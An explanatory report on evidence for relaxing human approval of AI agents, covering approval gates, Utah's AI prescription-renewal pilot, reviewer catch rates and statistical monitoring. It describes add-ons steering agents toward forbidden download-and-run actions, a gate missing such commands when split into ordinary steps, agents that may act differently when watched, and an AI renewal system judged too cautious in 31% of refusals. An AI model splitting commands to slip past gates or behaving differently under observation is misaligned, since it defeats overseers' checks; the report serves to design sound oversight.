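Always requiring approval for some actions works only if the approval gate detects them. In a live test, Taneja and Weber gave an agent 53 published add-ons whose instructions included a forbidden type of action, such as downloading a program from the internet and running it immediately. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the add-ons, and the gate stopped it in all 23 cases.

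The gate did worse on dangerous commands that had been rewritten without changing their effect, recognising an average of 52% across eight rewriting techniques. It caught every command hidden inside another command, but none of the three that split a download into separate steps: fetch the file, make it executable, run it. Each step looks like an ordinary shell command, and the proposal lets an agent run ordinary shell commands unattended after 59 clean approvals. A better record with harmless commands would therefore make it easier for this kind of harmful sequence to get through.

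Taneja and Weber do not claim that the gate withstands an adversary, but an agent can find the gap without being hostile. In another of their tests, a one-line installation failed and the agent split it into steps without being told to, though it only saved the file and read it.

### How users loosen approval without a rule

Users can switch the prompts off instead of following a formal rule. OpenClaw, whose agents use the add-ons in these tests, has said that once prompts arrive faster than users can read them, users turn on unattended mode, after which nobody reads any. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, described earlier, show the same behaviour on a larger scale.

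Those figures also suggest how slow a formal rule would feel. If users reject 3% of prompts, an agent would need about 168 reviewed actions on average to get 59 approvals in a row, and about 3,100 to get 149. Most users would probably switch the prompts off long before reviewing 3,100 actions.

It may therefore be safer to require less approval from the start. In the live test, the gate held or blocked commands 170 times, about 3.2 times per add-on. Letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would have removed 145 of these interruptions and left 25, or about one for every two add-ons. An operator could openly choose this without claiming that the agent had earned it, and people could focus on the remaining 25. However, as already described, a dangerous command split into harmless-looking steps would also run unattended.

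### Utah's prescription pilot

The most closely documented case of a staged reduction in review comes from medicine. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews prescriptions a clinician wrote. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

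Utah suspended some of its licensing rules to allow this. Both sides signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months, can be extended once by up to 12 more, and sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
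|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, but afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Two press accounts describe review plans that the signed agreement does not support. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system handles that class on its own. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases. The state can amend the agreement in writing, and the plan may have changed since it was signed.

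The difference between 250 cases in total and 250 per class is large, because the agreement's list of permitted drugs covers at least nine classes, from heart medicines to antidepressants. Spread evenly over nine classes, 250 cases would be about 28 per class. Zero errors in 250 cases would rule out an overall error rate above 1.2% at 95% confidence, but zero errors in 28 would rule out only rates above about 10% for a class.

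The agreement also counts patients rather than decisions, which is the better choice here. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Decisions about the same patient rely on much of the same medical history, so three renewals for one person are weaker evidence than three for different people. The retailer should count conversations for the same reason.

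### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on, physicians judged that decision right 69% of the time and too cautious the other 31%.

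Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and reports percentages but not the number of cases. Even if phase one had already covered 250 decisions, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and about 16 of those would have been disputed. With that record, the true rate of disputed renewals could still be as high as 13%.

The 91% figure is the fairer of the two headline figures. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a second reviewer would have questioned some of the renewals that the first accepted. The finding also suggests that many of the disputes reflect differences between physicians rather than errors by the AI.

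Both percentages also depend on the information the AI had gathered. A physician who reads the AI's notes can reject a bad conclusion but may not know about a symptom the AI never asked about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's existing health record, which would give reviewers an independent source to check the AI's notes against. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

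Doctronic had earlier told the state that its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the lower one is not evidence that the system got worse. The gap between them shows why a regulator should want a record of performance on the actual task.

### Objections and the state's reply

Doctors' organisations objected to the pilot from the beginning. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American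 College of Physicians opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time, and said that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and a licensed physician reviewed every refill in the first phase. These are good reasons not to stop phase one, but they don't answer the College's objection, which applies to phases two and three, when a prescription reaches the pharmacy before any physician has seen it.

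The safety evidence so far is reassuring but limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The state has since set up a working group with the licensing board, tightened its requirements on health records and removed one drug from the list.

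After seven months, Doctronic was still in phase one. If the reason is a shortage of patients, phase two will be slow. At under 250 patients in seven months, 1,000 more would take over two years, which is longer than the agreement can last even with an extension. The state had meanwhile expanded the experiment to four such pilots by October 2026, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

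### A gate without a pass mark

The agreement lists several benchmarks for phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required value for any of them and no maximum number of errors. As written, phase one ends when 250 patients have passed through it, regardless of how many decisions physicians disputed. The state can end the agreement at any time and can demand a plan if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, so officials may well refuse to let a poor system advance, but that would be left to their judgement.

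A demonstration plan would have set the number beforehand. To keep the chance of passing a system with a 3% error rate below 5%, the state could allow at most two errors in 250 independent decisions. A system with a 1% error rate would then pass only 54% of the time, so the state would need a longer first phase to pass good systems more often.

Utah set pass marks for Legion, whose system renews prescriptions and must hand over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 decisions, reviewed before they take effect, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

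| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 3% | 13% | almost none |

Legion's two stages together are much stricter than the retailer's test, but the weaker stage comes first, and it decides whether prescriptions may go out before a physician has seen them. One bad system in eight would pass the first stage, and its errors would reach patients before the second stage detected the problem. A limit of two disagreements in the first stage would have provided more protection at the point where errors do the most damage.

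Pass marks based on agreement can be set too high if reviewers often disagree with each other. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of passing Legion's first stage, and the more generous 97% would also fail. But if two physicians reviewing the same renewal agree only about nine times in ten, even an excellent system could not reliably score 98% unless its cases were easier or its reviewers gave it the benefit of the doubt. A better test would have a panel decide which disputed renewals were actually wrong, without knowing how close the system was to failing, and would set a limit on those errors.

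Changes to the system would also make its record weaker evidence of its reliability. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that physicians found many of the AI's refusals too cautious, and that the company can tune it to approve more renewals. The extra approvals would come from borderline cases that the AI now refuses, and its record on easier cases is little evidence of how well it would handle these. The state says it is in no hurry for this to happen. If it does, physicians should review the newly approved kinds of case from the beginning, as they should for the injectable drugs that Doctronic hopes to add.

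In phase three, the monthly checks can miss errors. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would check 50 to 100 of them. With a 3% error rate, 50 checks would find no errors 22% of the time. The agreement has no rule like Dodge's that restores full review after an error, so restoring it also depends on someone deciding to act.

### Releasing only the answers a model is sure of

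Pheo's gate and the Utah agreement loosen review for a whole class of work. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, loosen it according to how confident a model is in each answer. In their example, a hospital runs its own model for clinical questions, and its contract allows errors in at most 5% of released answers. The hospital keeps retraining the model on its own data, so a test that assumes a fixed model doesn't apply.

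The contract limits errors as a share of released answers. If a model produces 1,000 answers, releases 100 and gets 20 of those wrong, those 20 errors are 2% of all its answers but 20% of the answers people received. Khosravi and Huo argue that the closest earlier method limits released errors as a share of all answers, which a model could keep low by withholding most of them.

Their method works as follows:

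1. The model answers each question five times. The share of answers that agree with the majority, adjusted against past results, becomes a confidence score.
2. The operator chooses 15 possible cut-offs for the score, from strict to permissive.
3. A separate e-process for each cut-off tests the hypothesis that at least *r* of the answers within it are wrong, where *r* is the permitted error rate.
4. The model releases answers within the most permissive cut-off that has passed its test. If none has passed, it releases nothing.

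Each e-process starts at 1. When an answer falls within the cut-off, an automatic checker marks it right or wrong, and the e-process is multiplied by

1 + λr if the answer is right, or 1 − λ(1 − r) if it is wrong.

Answers outside the cut-off leave the e-process unchanged. The method fixes the size of the bet, λ, before the result is known. If the true error rate is *r*, the average multiplier is (1 − r)(1 + λr) + r(1 − λ(1 − r)) = 1, so the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies. Wald's likelihood ratio is a special case. Setting *r* to 3% and λ to 0.687 gives the e-process in the retailer's test.

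Khosravi and Huo apply the Bonferroni correction to the 15 cut-offs and reserve some of the permitted risk for new tests after the model changes. With a total risk of 5%, a cut-off must reach 493 instead of 20 to pass the first test. If the retailer kept its own λ, a cut-off with a perfect record would pass after 304 actions.

Khosravi and Huo choose λ from the data, and their formula gives very small bets when the error limit is low. For a perfect record, λ = r/(1 − r)², or about 0.032 when *r* is 3%. Each clean action then multiplies the e-process by only 1.00096, so passing takes about 6,500 clean actions. They prove that the waiting time grows at the best possible rate as an agent's error rate approaches the limit, but it can still be longer than necessary by a large constant factor. A retailer with a reasonable guess at its agent's error rate would do far better to set λ from that guess,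 since a bad guess would make the test slower but no less safe.

### What the experiments found

Khosravi and Huo ran the method on 480 streams of questions from eight specialist benchmarks in medicine, law, finance and science. They added 160 streams arranged in the most difficult order possible, and five runs, totalling 10,300 questions, in which the model kept learning. The models got between 5% and 34% of answers wrong. Of the ten methods they compared directly, theirs was the only one that both kept its error guarantee and released some answers in every setting. They designed the comparison around the requirements their method meets, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

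The guarantee is also looser than the hospital's contract. It holds at every moment, with high probability, but it limits the error rate among released answers to *r* plus a margin that shrinks as more answers go out. The main part of the margin is a constant times

√[(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e)) / N],

where *N* is the number of released answers and δ is the permitted risk. If the constant were 1 and δ were 5%, the margin would be about 7 percentage points after 1,000 answers and 0.7 after 100,000. For a contract limit of 5%, the first of these is too large to be much help, although Khosravi and Huo object to other methods precisely because they tolerate a burst of early failures. The proof further assumes that less confident answers are wrong at least as often as confident ones, and that the model does not drift too far between tests.

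The automatic checker matters as much as the statistics, because the guarantee covers only the errors that the checker catches. In the hospital, it applies rules about dosage, drugs that a patient should not take, and citations of guidelines. The method is most useful when the checker's result arrives after an answer has gone out, because if the result came earlier, the hospital could withhold any answer that failed.

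The retailer can check most of the support agent's work only by human review. While people approve every action, it could run the 15 tests on their decisions without extra reviews and find out whether the agent's confidence predicts its errors. It might then let the agent make address changes without approval when it is confident, and keep approving everything else. The tests would then need separate reviews of those address changes. Reviewers could check a random tenth of them and the e-process would stay valid, but evidence that the agent had got worse would arrive a tenth as fast.

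## What a clean record under review does not show

Every test so far counts interventions, but the retailer wants to limit errors. The running example treated the two as equal by assuming that reviewers catch every error and reject no correct actions. If reviewers miss errors, a test can meet its calculated 5% risk and still loosen review for most bad agents, because the calculation covers only what reviewers reject.

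### Errors that reviewers miss

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its actions wrong. Reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors (their catch rate) and wrongly reject a share *f* of the correct actions. The intervention rate is then

cp + f(1 − p).

If reviewers catch half of the errors and never reject a correct action, an intervention rate of 1% means an error rate of 2%. The next table shows how missed errors affect the retailer's fixed-size test, which loosens review if there are at most 7 interventions in 436 actions.

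| Catch rate | Error rate behind a 1% intervention rate | Chance that an agent with a 3% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% | 67% |
| 39% | 2.6% | 86% |

The 39% in the last row comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't find the misses by asking its reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed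 the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

A single catch rate leaves out large differences between people and between tasks. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. A retailer that measured its reviewers on address changes would know little about how well they check refunds.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for a different kind of work. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. They recognised 39%, 52% or 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work, though each display came with different questions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In a later study,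 participants using a redesigned display found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Field data are scarcer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with several agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents also caught errors, so the person might have found more as the only reviewer.

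None of the participants reviewed customer-support actions professionally. Trained reviewers with a clear refund policy may well do better, but they also have to catch errors that are much rarer. Two-thirds of the tasks in the Python experiment began with defective code, whereas the retailer's reviewers may see one error in a hundred actions. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that seeing failures keeps people alert. If so, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as an agent improved. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a related result for AI reviewers, which checked more of a draft when told that its error rate was higher.

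Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 among 95 reviewers of another agent, Devin. Better code could explain some of this, but changes in the reviewers' comments pointed more towards habit. If the retailer's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, its intervention rate would halve, and the agent would seem to have improved when it had not changed.

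More review can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that a harmful action is more likely to get through in the longer queue. Even the most attentive reviewer cannot see some errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 cases, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

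Wrongful rejections, by contrast, make the agent look worse than it is. If reviewers catch half of the errors but also reject 0.5% of correct actions, an intervention rate of 1% corresponds to an error rate of about 1%. The missed errors and wrongful rejections cancel in the total, but half of the agent's errors still reach customers. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When several reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, *Oversight Has a Capacity* found only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

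### Measuring the catch rate

The retailer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. It mixes wrong actions that resemble the agent's real mistakes into the queue, and the software blocks any that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 40% to 60%. An intervention rate of 1% on the agent's own actions then corresponds to an error rate between about 1.7% and 2.5%.

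The retailer can then correct its tests by multiplying both its rates by the catch rate. If reviewers catch half the errors, they intervene in only 1.5% of the actions of an agent with a 3% error rate. The zero-failure plan therefore needs 199 clean actions instead of 99, and the e-process needs 297 instead of 147. With a catch rate of 40%, the cautious end of the interval, the zero-failure plan needs 249.

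Planted errors tend to make reviewers look better than they are. These errors may be easier to spot than real mistakes, and frequent ones may keep reviewers unusually alert. With 10,000 actions a day, the retailer could plant one error in every 200 actions and still have 100 results after two days.

A second review gives an estimate of how many of the agent's real mistakes the first reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 actions and correctly reject 100. A senior reviewer then re-examines a random 1,000 of the 9,900 approved actions and finds 10 errors. That implies about 99 missed errors among all the approved actions, so the first reviewers caught roughly half of the agent's errors.

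The senior reviewer must check a sample of the approved actions. In Utah's prescription pilot, the second physician saw only disputed renewals and so could never find an error that the first had missed. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the statistical treatment of this problem to Begg and Greenes (1983), who showed that an analysis is biased if it ignores how a first screening determined which cases were definitively checked.

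If the senior reviewer also misses errors, the overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose both independently check the same 10,000 actions. The first finds 100 errors and the second finds 120, of which 60 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught half of the errors the second found, which implies about 200 errors in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the true total would be above 200, because errors that neither reviewer can see never enter the calculation.

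An automatic reviewer could lower the cost of this checking. Ham and colleagues extend Wald's test so that, for each item, the company can ask a cheap AI judge, a person, or the judge and then a person. In their simulations, which varied the price of human review, this cost up to 36% less than using only people or only the judge, whichever was cheaper. The company can learn how reliable the judge is by running a pilot where a person checks the same items. But the method assumes that a person's verdict is always correct, so the retailer would first have to measure its human catch rate.

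### When review changes the outcome

Even if reviewers caught every error, the recorded error rate would differ from the agent's error rate without review, because correcting an agent changes what it does next. Suppose the agent opens the wrong customer's account in 5% of conversations, and each conversation has five actions. A reviewer who corrects the first action prevents the other four errors, so reviewers intervene on 1% of actions. If nobody corrects the first action, all five are wrong and the error rate is 5%. The 1% intervention rate would be accurate, but the agent working alone would be far above the 3% error rate that the retailer considers unacceptable.

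Finished work is an even less reliable measure of the agent's own performance. If the agent gets 3% of its actions wrong and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, customers experience an error rate of 0.6%, which depends on both the agent and its reviewers. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that the approval record used for their gate cannot separate the agent's contribution from the reviewers'.

The retailer can separate them by leaving some actions unreviewed at random and comparing the results. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this for individual tool calls in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Their main test used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which a customer-support agent deals with simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the software froze the proposal, then either sent it to a reviewer or ran it immediately, at random and with equal probability. The reviewer could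 approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. At the end of the conversation, the benchmark scored whether the agent had completed the task.

One set of randomised conversations can answer several questions. For a proposed order cancellation, for example, Sawarni and colleagues estimate:

- how much reviewing this call changes the chance of final success if coin tosses continue to decide later reviews
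- how much it changes that chance if nobody reviews anything afterwards
- how much the company gains by reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, compared with reviewing nothing.

The first estimate needs the fewest assumptions. A model predicts the chance of success from the conversation so far, giving *m*₁ if the call is reviewed and *m*₀ if it is not. The analyst then corrects these predictions using what happened. If *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *A* is 1 for review and 0 for none, and *e* is the probability of review, each call contributes

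m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀).

Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of success with review and 70% without. If a call was assigned to review by a coin flip with *e* at one half, it contributes 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.50 if the task succeeded and 0.10 − 2 × 0.80 = −1.50 if it failed. Because the analyst knows the probability of review exactly, averaging these contributions over many calls gives the true effect even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make the estimate noisier.

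The other two estimates must account for later reviews that happened in the experiment but wouldn't have happened under the policy being evaluated. They assume the effect of review follows a particular formula and can be wrong if it doesn't. Sawarni and colleagues checked this by running nine review policies directly, with 456 conversations each. The direct result fell inside the estimated 95% interval for eight of them.

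In 2,280 conversations with an agent based on a small model, GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes clearly raised the chance of success, while the result for payment changes was inconclusive. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing one type of these calls, look-ups of customer account details, helped. A company that looked only at the average would have stopped reviewing these look-ups too.

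Some of these findings may be due to chance. In a second benchmark, which simulates a phone, Sawarni and colleagues report effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons. If review had no effect in any group, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. They recommend confirming promising results in a separate trial. The agents they tested were also fairly weak, and the reviewer was another model, GPT-6 Luna, so the results do not measure the value of human review.

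The benchmark scores every conversation by the same rules, whether or not a review took place. The retailer could approximate this by having an auditor check finished conversations without knowing which actions a colleague had reviewed.

Random skipping also lets real errors through. If the agent gets 3% of its 10,000 daily actions wrong and a fair coin decides whether each action is reviewed, about 150 errors a day go unchecked. The method works with any known skip probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the retailer could skip 5% of reviews and let through about 15 errors a day. It would then wait longer for an answer, since only 500 actions a day would go unreviewed.

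Even a small probability of skipping review is too high for actions such as deleting an account or issuing a very large refund, where one error may be irreversible. If the retailer always reviews these actions, it cannot use the experiment to estimate what would happen without review. It could let the agent attempt them unreviewed in a simulation, or keep requiring approval.

An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching, so the software should not reveal before an action whether it has been randomly selected for review.

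### Changes that end a permission

Even a well-measured record describes the agent and its work as they were when reviewers collected it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies. A trading agent's test results may be sound but stop applying when a market crisis breaks the assumptions behind them, even though the agent has not changed. Similarly, the retailer's record could stop applying if a product recall brings a surge of refund requests.

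*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists six kinds of change that can make a permission out of date. The examples in this table apply that list to the retailer.

| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier switches to a new model | Measure the agent again, and continue only if the permission covers this kind of change |
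| Tools or access | The agent gains a tool for issuing gift cards | Work out again what the agent can affect; reduce its authority or request a new, limited permission |
| Delegation | The agent passes refunds to a second agent | Give the second agent less authority, tied to its part of the task |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting replies to sending them | Set separate permissions for each phase |
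| Source of its instructions | Text from a customer's email becomes a lasting rule in the agent's memory | Record where content came from, limit what the agent stores, and review high-impact actions |
| Safeguards | Someone disables the log that allows refunds to be reversed | Stop the affected actions until someone outside the agent's control approves the change |

Not every change on the list should cancel a permission. Zhang and Zhang propose that whoever grants a permission should state in advance which changes it survives. Any other change would suspend it before the agent's next significant action, even if that action would be harmless. Requiring a new permission after every change would be safe but would reject many harmless updates. Checking only for new tools would miss the fourth row, where the software is identical and only the consequences of its actions have changed.

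After a model change, the time needed to build a new record depends on how common the action is. At 10,000 actions a day, the retailer could collect another 147 clean cases in about 20 minutes of operation, so it has little reason to carry over the old record. At five actions a day, 147 clean cases take a month, and the retailer may prefer to review such actions permanently.

Suspension also has to apply to actions already under way. Shajari gives the example of a trade that the system approves and queues just before the agent's limit falls. His system numbers each version of the agent's authority and checks the number again just before the trade happens, so an approval given under the old limit no longer works. He tested this only in a simulated trading system. The retailer would need a similar check for refunds approved in the evening and paid the next morning.

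### Why good performance should not raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang also want every permission to have a fixed ceiling, a complete list of the effects the agent may ever have under that permission. Below the ceiling, a good record can expand what the agent does without approval, and a bad one can reduce it. If the system proposes a new level of authority, the agent receives only the part that lies within the ceiling.

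For the retailer, the ceiling might allow address changes and refunds of up to $50. With a clean record, the agent could move from needing approval for every refund to issuing refunds of up to $20 unattended, and later up to $50. No number of clean refunds would let it issue a $500 refund or delete an account. An authorized manager could make a new decision to grant a higher ceiling, but the software could never do so automatically based on a count of clean refunds. Taneja and Weber's gate has the same effect for 13 classes of action, which never qualify for unattended use.

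One reason for the ceiling is security. An agent's tests and task history often come from the same sessions that could earn it more authority, so an agent manipulated by an attacker could help produce the evidence for its own promotion. A record of competent work is also weak evidence that the agent would resist such an attack. Another reason is statistical, since an agent that has only ever issued refunds of up to $50 has no record of issuing larger ones.

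Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds under two conditions. A monitor outside the agent's control must check every significant action, and the action must have no effects beyond those the monitor approved. The actual effects then lie within the approved ones, which lie within the agent's current authority, which lies within the ceiling. The second condition is difficult to meet. For example, an agent that mishandles files would violate it by running a harmless-looking command that launches a hidden script. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often real agents change in ways that matter or how many harmless updates their rule would interrupt. They acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is a policy decision. A ceiling that is too high offers little protection, but lowering it too far would return people to approving requests all day.

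### Detecting a decline after review loosens

A supplier may alter a model without announcing it, or customers may gradually start asking harder questions. Random audits can reveal such changes, but the retailer needs a rule for when the results justify an alarm.

Ewan Page of Cambridge University published such a rule in 1954, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM. For the retailer, it uses the score from Wald's test with the signs reversed, so each audited error adds 1.099 and each correct action subtracts 0.0204. Whenever the score would fall below zero, it stays at zero:

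Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ),

where *x*ₙ is the amount that audited action *n* adds or subtracts. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

The floor at zero stops an agent from building up credit, as the second line did in the military handbook's production test. Without the floor, 10,000 audited actions at a 1% error rate would lower the score to about −92, and it would take about 84 extra errors to bring it back to zero.

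Suppose the retailer audits 10% of actions and sets the threshold at ln 1,000, about 6.91. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the score rises by an average of 0.0132 per audited action. The alarm then takes about 525 audited actions (6.91 / 0.0132), or roughly 5,250 actions in total, including about 157 errors. This estimate ignores the floor, which shortens the wait, and it ignores that the last error usually carries the score past the threshold, which lengthens it. Allowing for both gives about 480 audited actions. The next table makes both corrections and assumes that the score is at zero when the error rate changes.

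| New error rate | Audited actions before the alarm | All actions before the alarm | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 16,000 | 320 |
| 3% | 480 | 4,800 | 144 |
| 5% | 195 | 1,950 | 98 |
| 10% | 79 | 790 | 79 |

Auditors see only about a tenth of the errors in the last column. A small decline lets through more errors in total than a large one because it takes much longer to detect.

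A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so the retailer must choose how often it can tolerate one. If the error rate stays at 1%, this threshold gives a false alarm about every 157,000 audited actions on average, or every five months at 1,000 audits a day. With a lower threshold of ln 100, the CUSUM would detect a rise to 3% after about 305 audited actions but raise a false alarm about every two weeks. The audit rate has a much larger effect on how many errors get through. If the retailer kept the original threshold but audited 1% of actions instead of 10%, about 48,000 actions, including about 1,440 errors, would pass before it detected the same rise.

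The alarm should restore full review automatically, as a single defect did under Dodge's factory plan.

Missed errors weaken this protection too. If auditors catch only half of the errors, an agent with a 3% error rate appears to have a 1.5% rate. The score falls on average at any apparent rate below 1.82%, so it would reach the threshold only by chance. That would take about 7,000 audited actions, during which the agent would make about 2,100 errors. If the retailer knows what share of errors auditors catch, it can rebuild the score to distinguish 0.5% from 1.5%, and detection then takes about 970 audited actions.

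### Stopping a single run that is going wrong

A CUSUM detects a decline across many conversations, but it cannot prevent a failure in the conversation in progress. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that works within a single run. After each step, a verifier, usually another AI model, scores how well the run is going. The test then computes how many times more likely the scores so far are in a run that fails than in one that succeeds. This ratio is an e-process for the hypothesis that the run will succeed, so stopping the run when the ratio reaches 20 would stop at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last.

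Nobody knows the ratio exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it from past runs whose outcomes are known. A simple statistical model predicts the chance of success from the scores up to each step. Suppose 80% of runs succeed overall, but the scores after three steps imply a 30% chance of success. The ratio is then (0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2), or about 9.3. A company that accepts false alarms in 20% of successful runs would stop this run, because its threshold is 5. If it accepted them in only 10%, the threshold would be 10 and the run would continue.

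The estimate can be wrong, and runs are often too short to need a guarantee that holds indefinitely. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore prefer to set the threshold from a separate set of successful runs, using the highest ratio each reached. They found that a few hundred past runs were enough to control false alarms. On one set of questions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 50%, this method stopped 81% of failing runs and 48% of successful ones, while the fixed threshold stopped 62% of failing runs and 21% of successful ones. These are high false-alarm rates for a customer-support agent, though a false alarm does less harm if it only sends the conversation to a person. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping doubtful runs early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 81% of the text it would otherwise have generated.

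Unlike the retailer's α, the 5% here limits how often the test stops a good run. It doesn't limit how many bad runs continue to the end. The number of bad runs the test catches depends on the verifier and on how many steps it can score. A support conversation with five actions gives the test few chances to detect a problem. With 2,000 such conversations a day, a 5% limit would also send up to about 100 good conversations to a person.

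The past runs must resemble the current ones, so a new model or a new type of request requires new calibration data. The past runs must also be labeled correctly. If reviewers had missed half of the failures, the test would be calibrated on many failed runs labeled as successes, and it would be less likely to stop a later run that failed in the same way.
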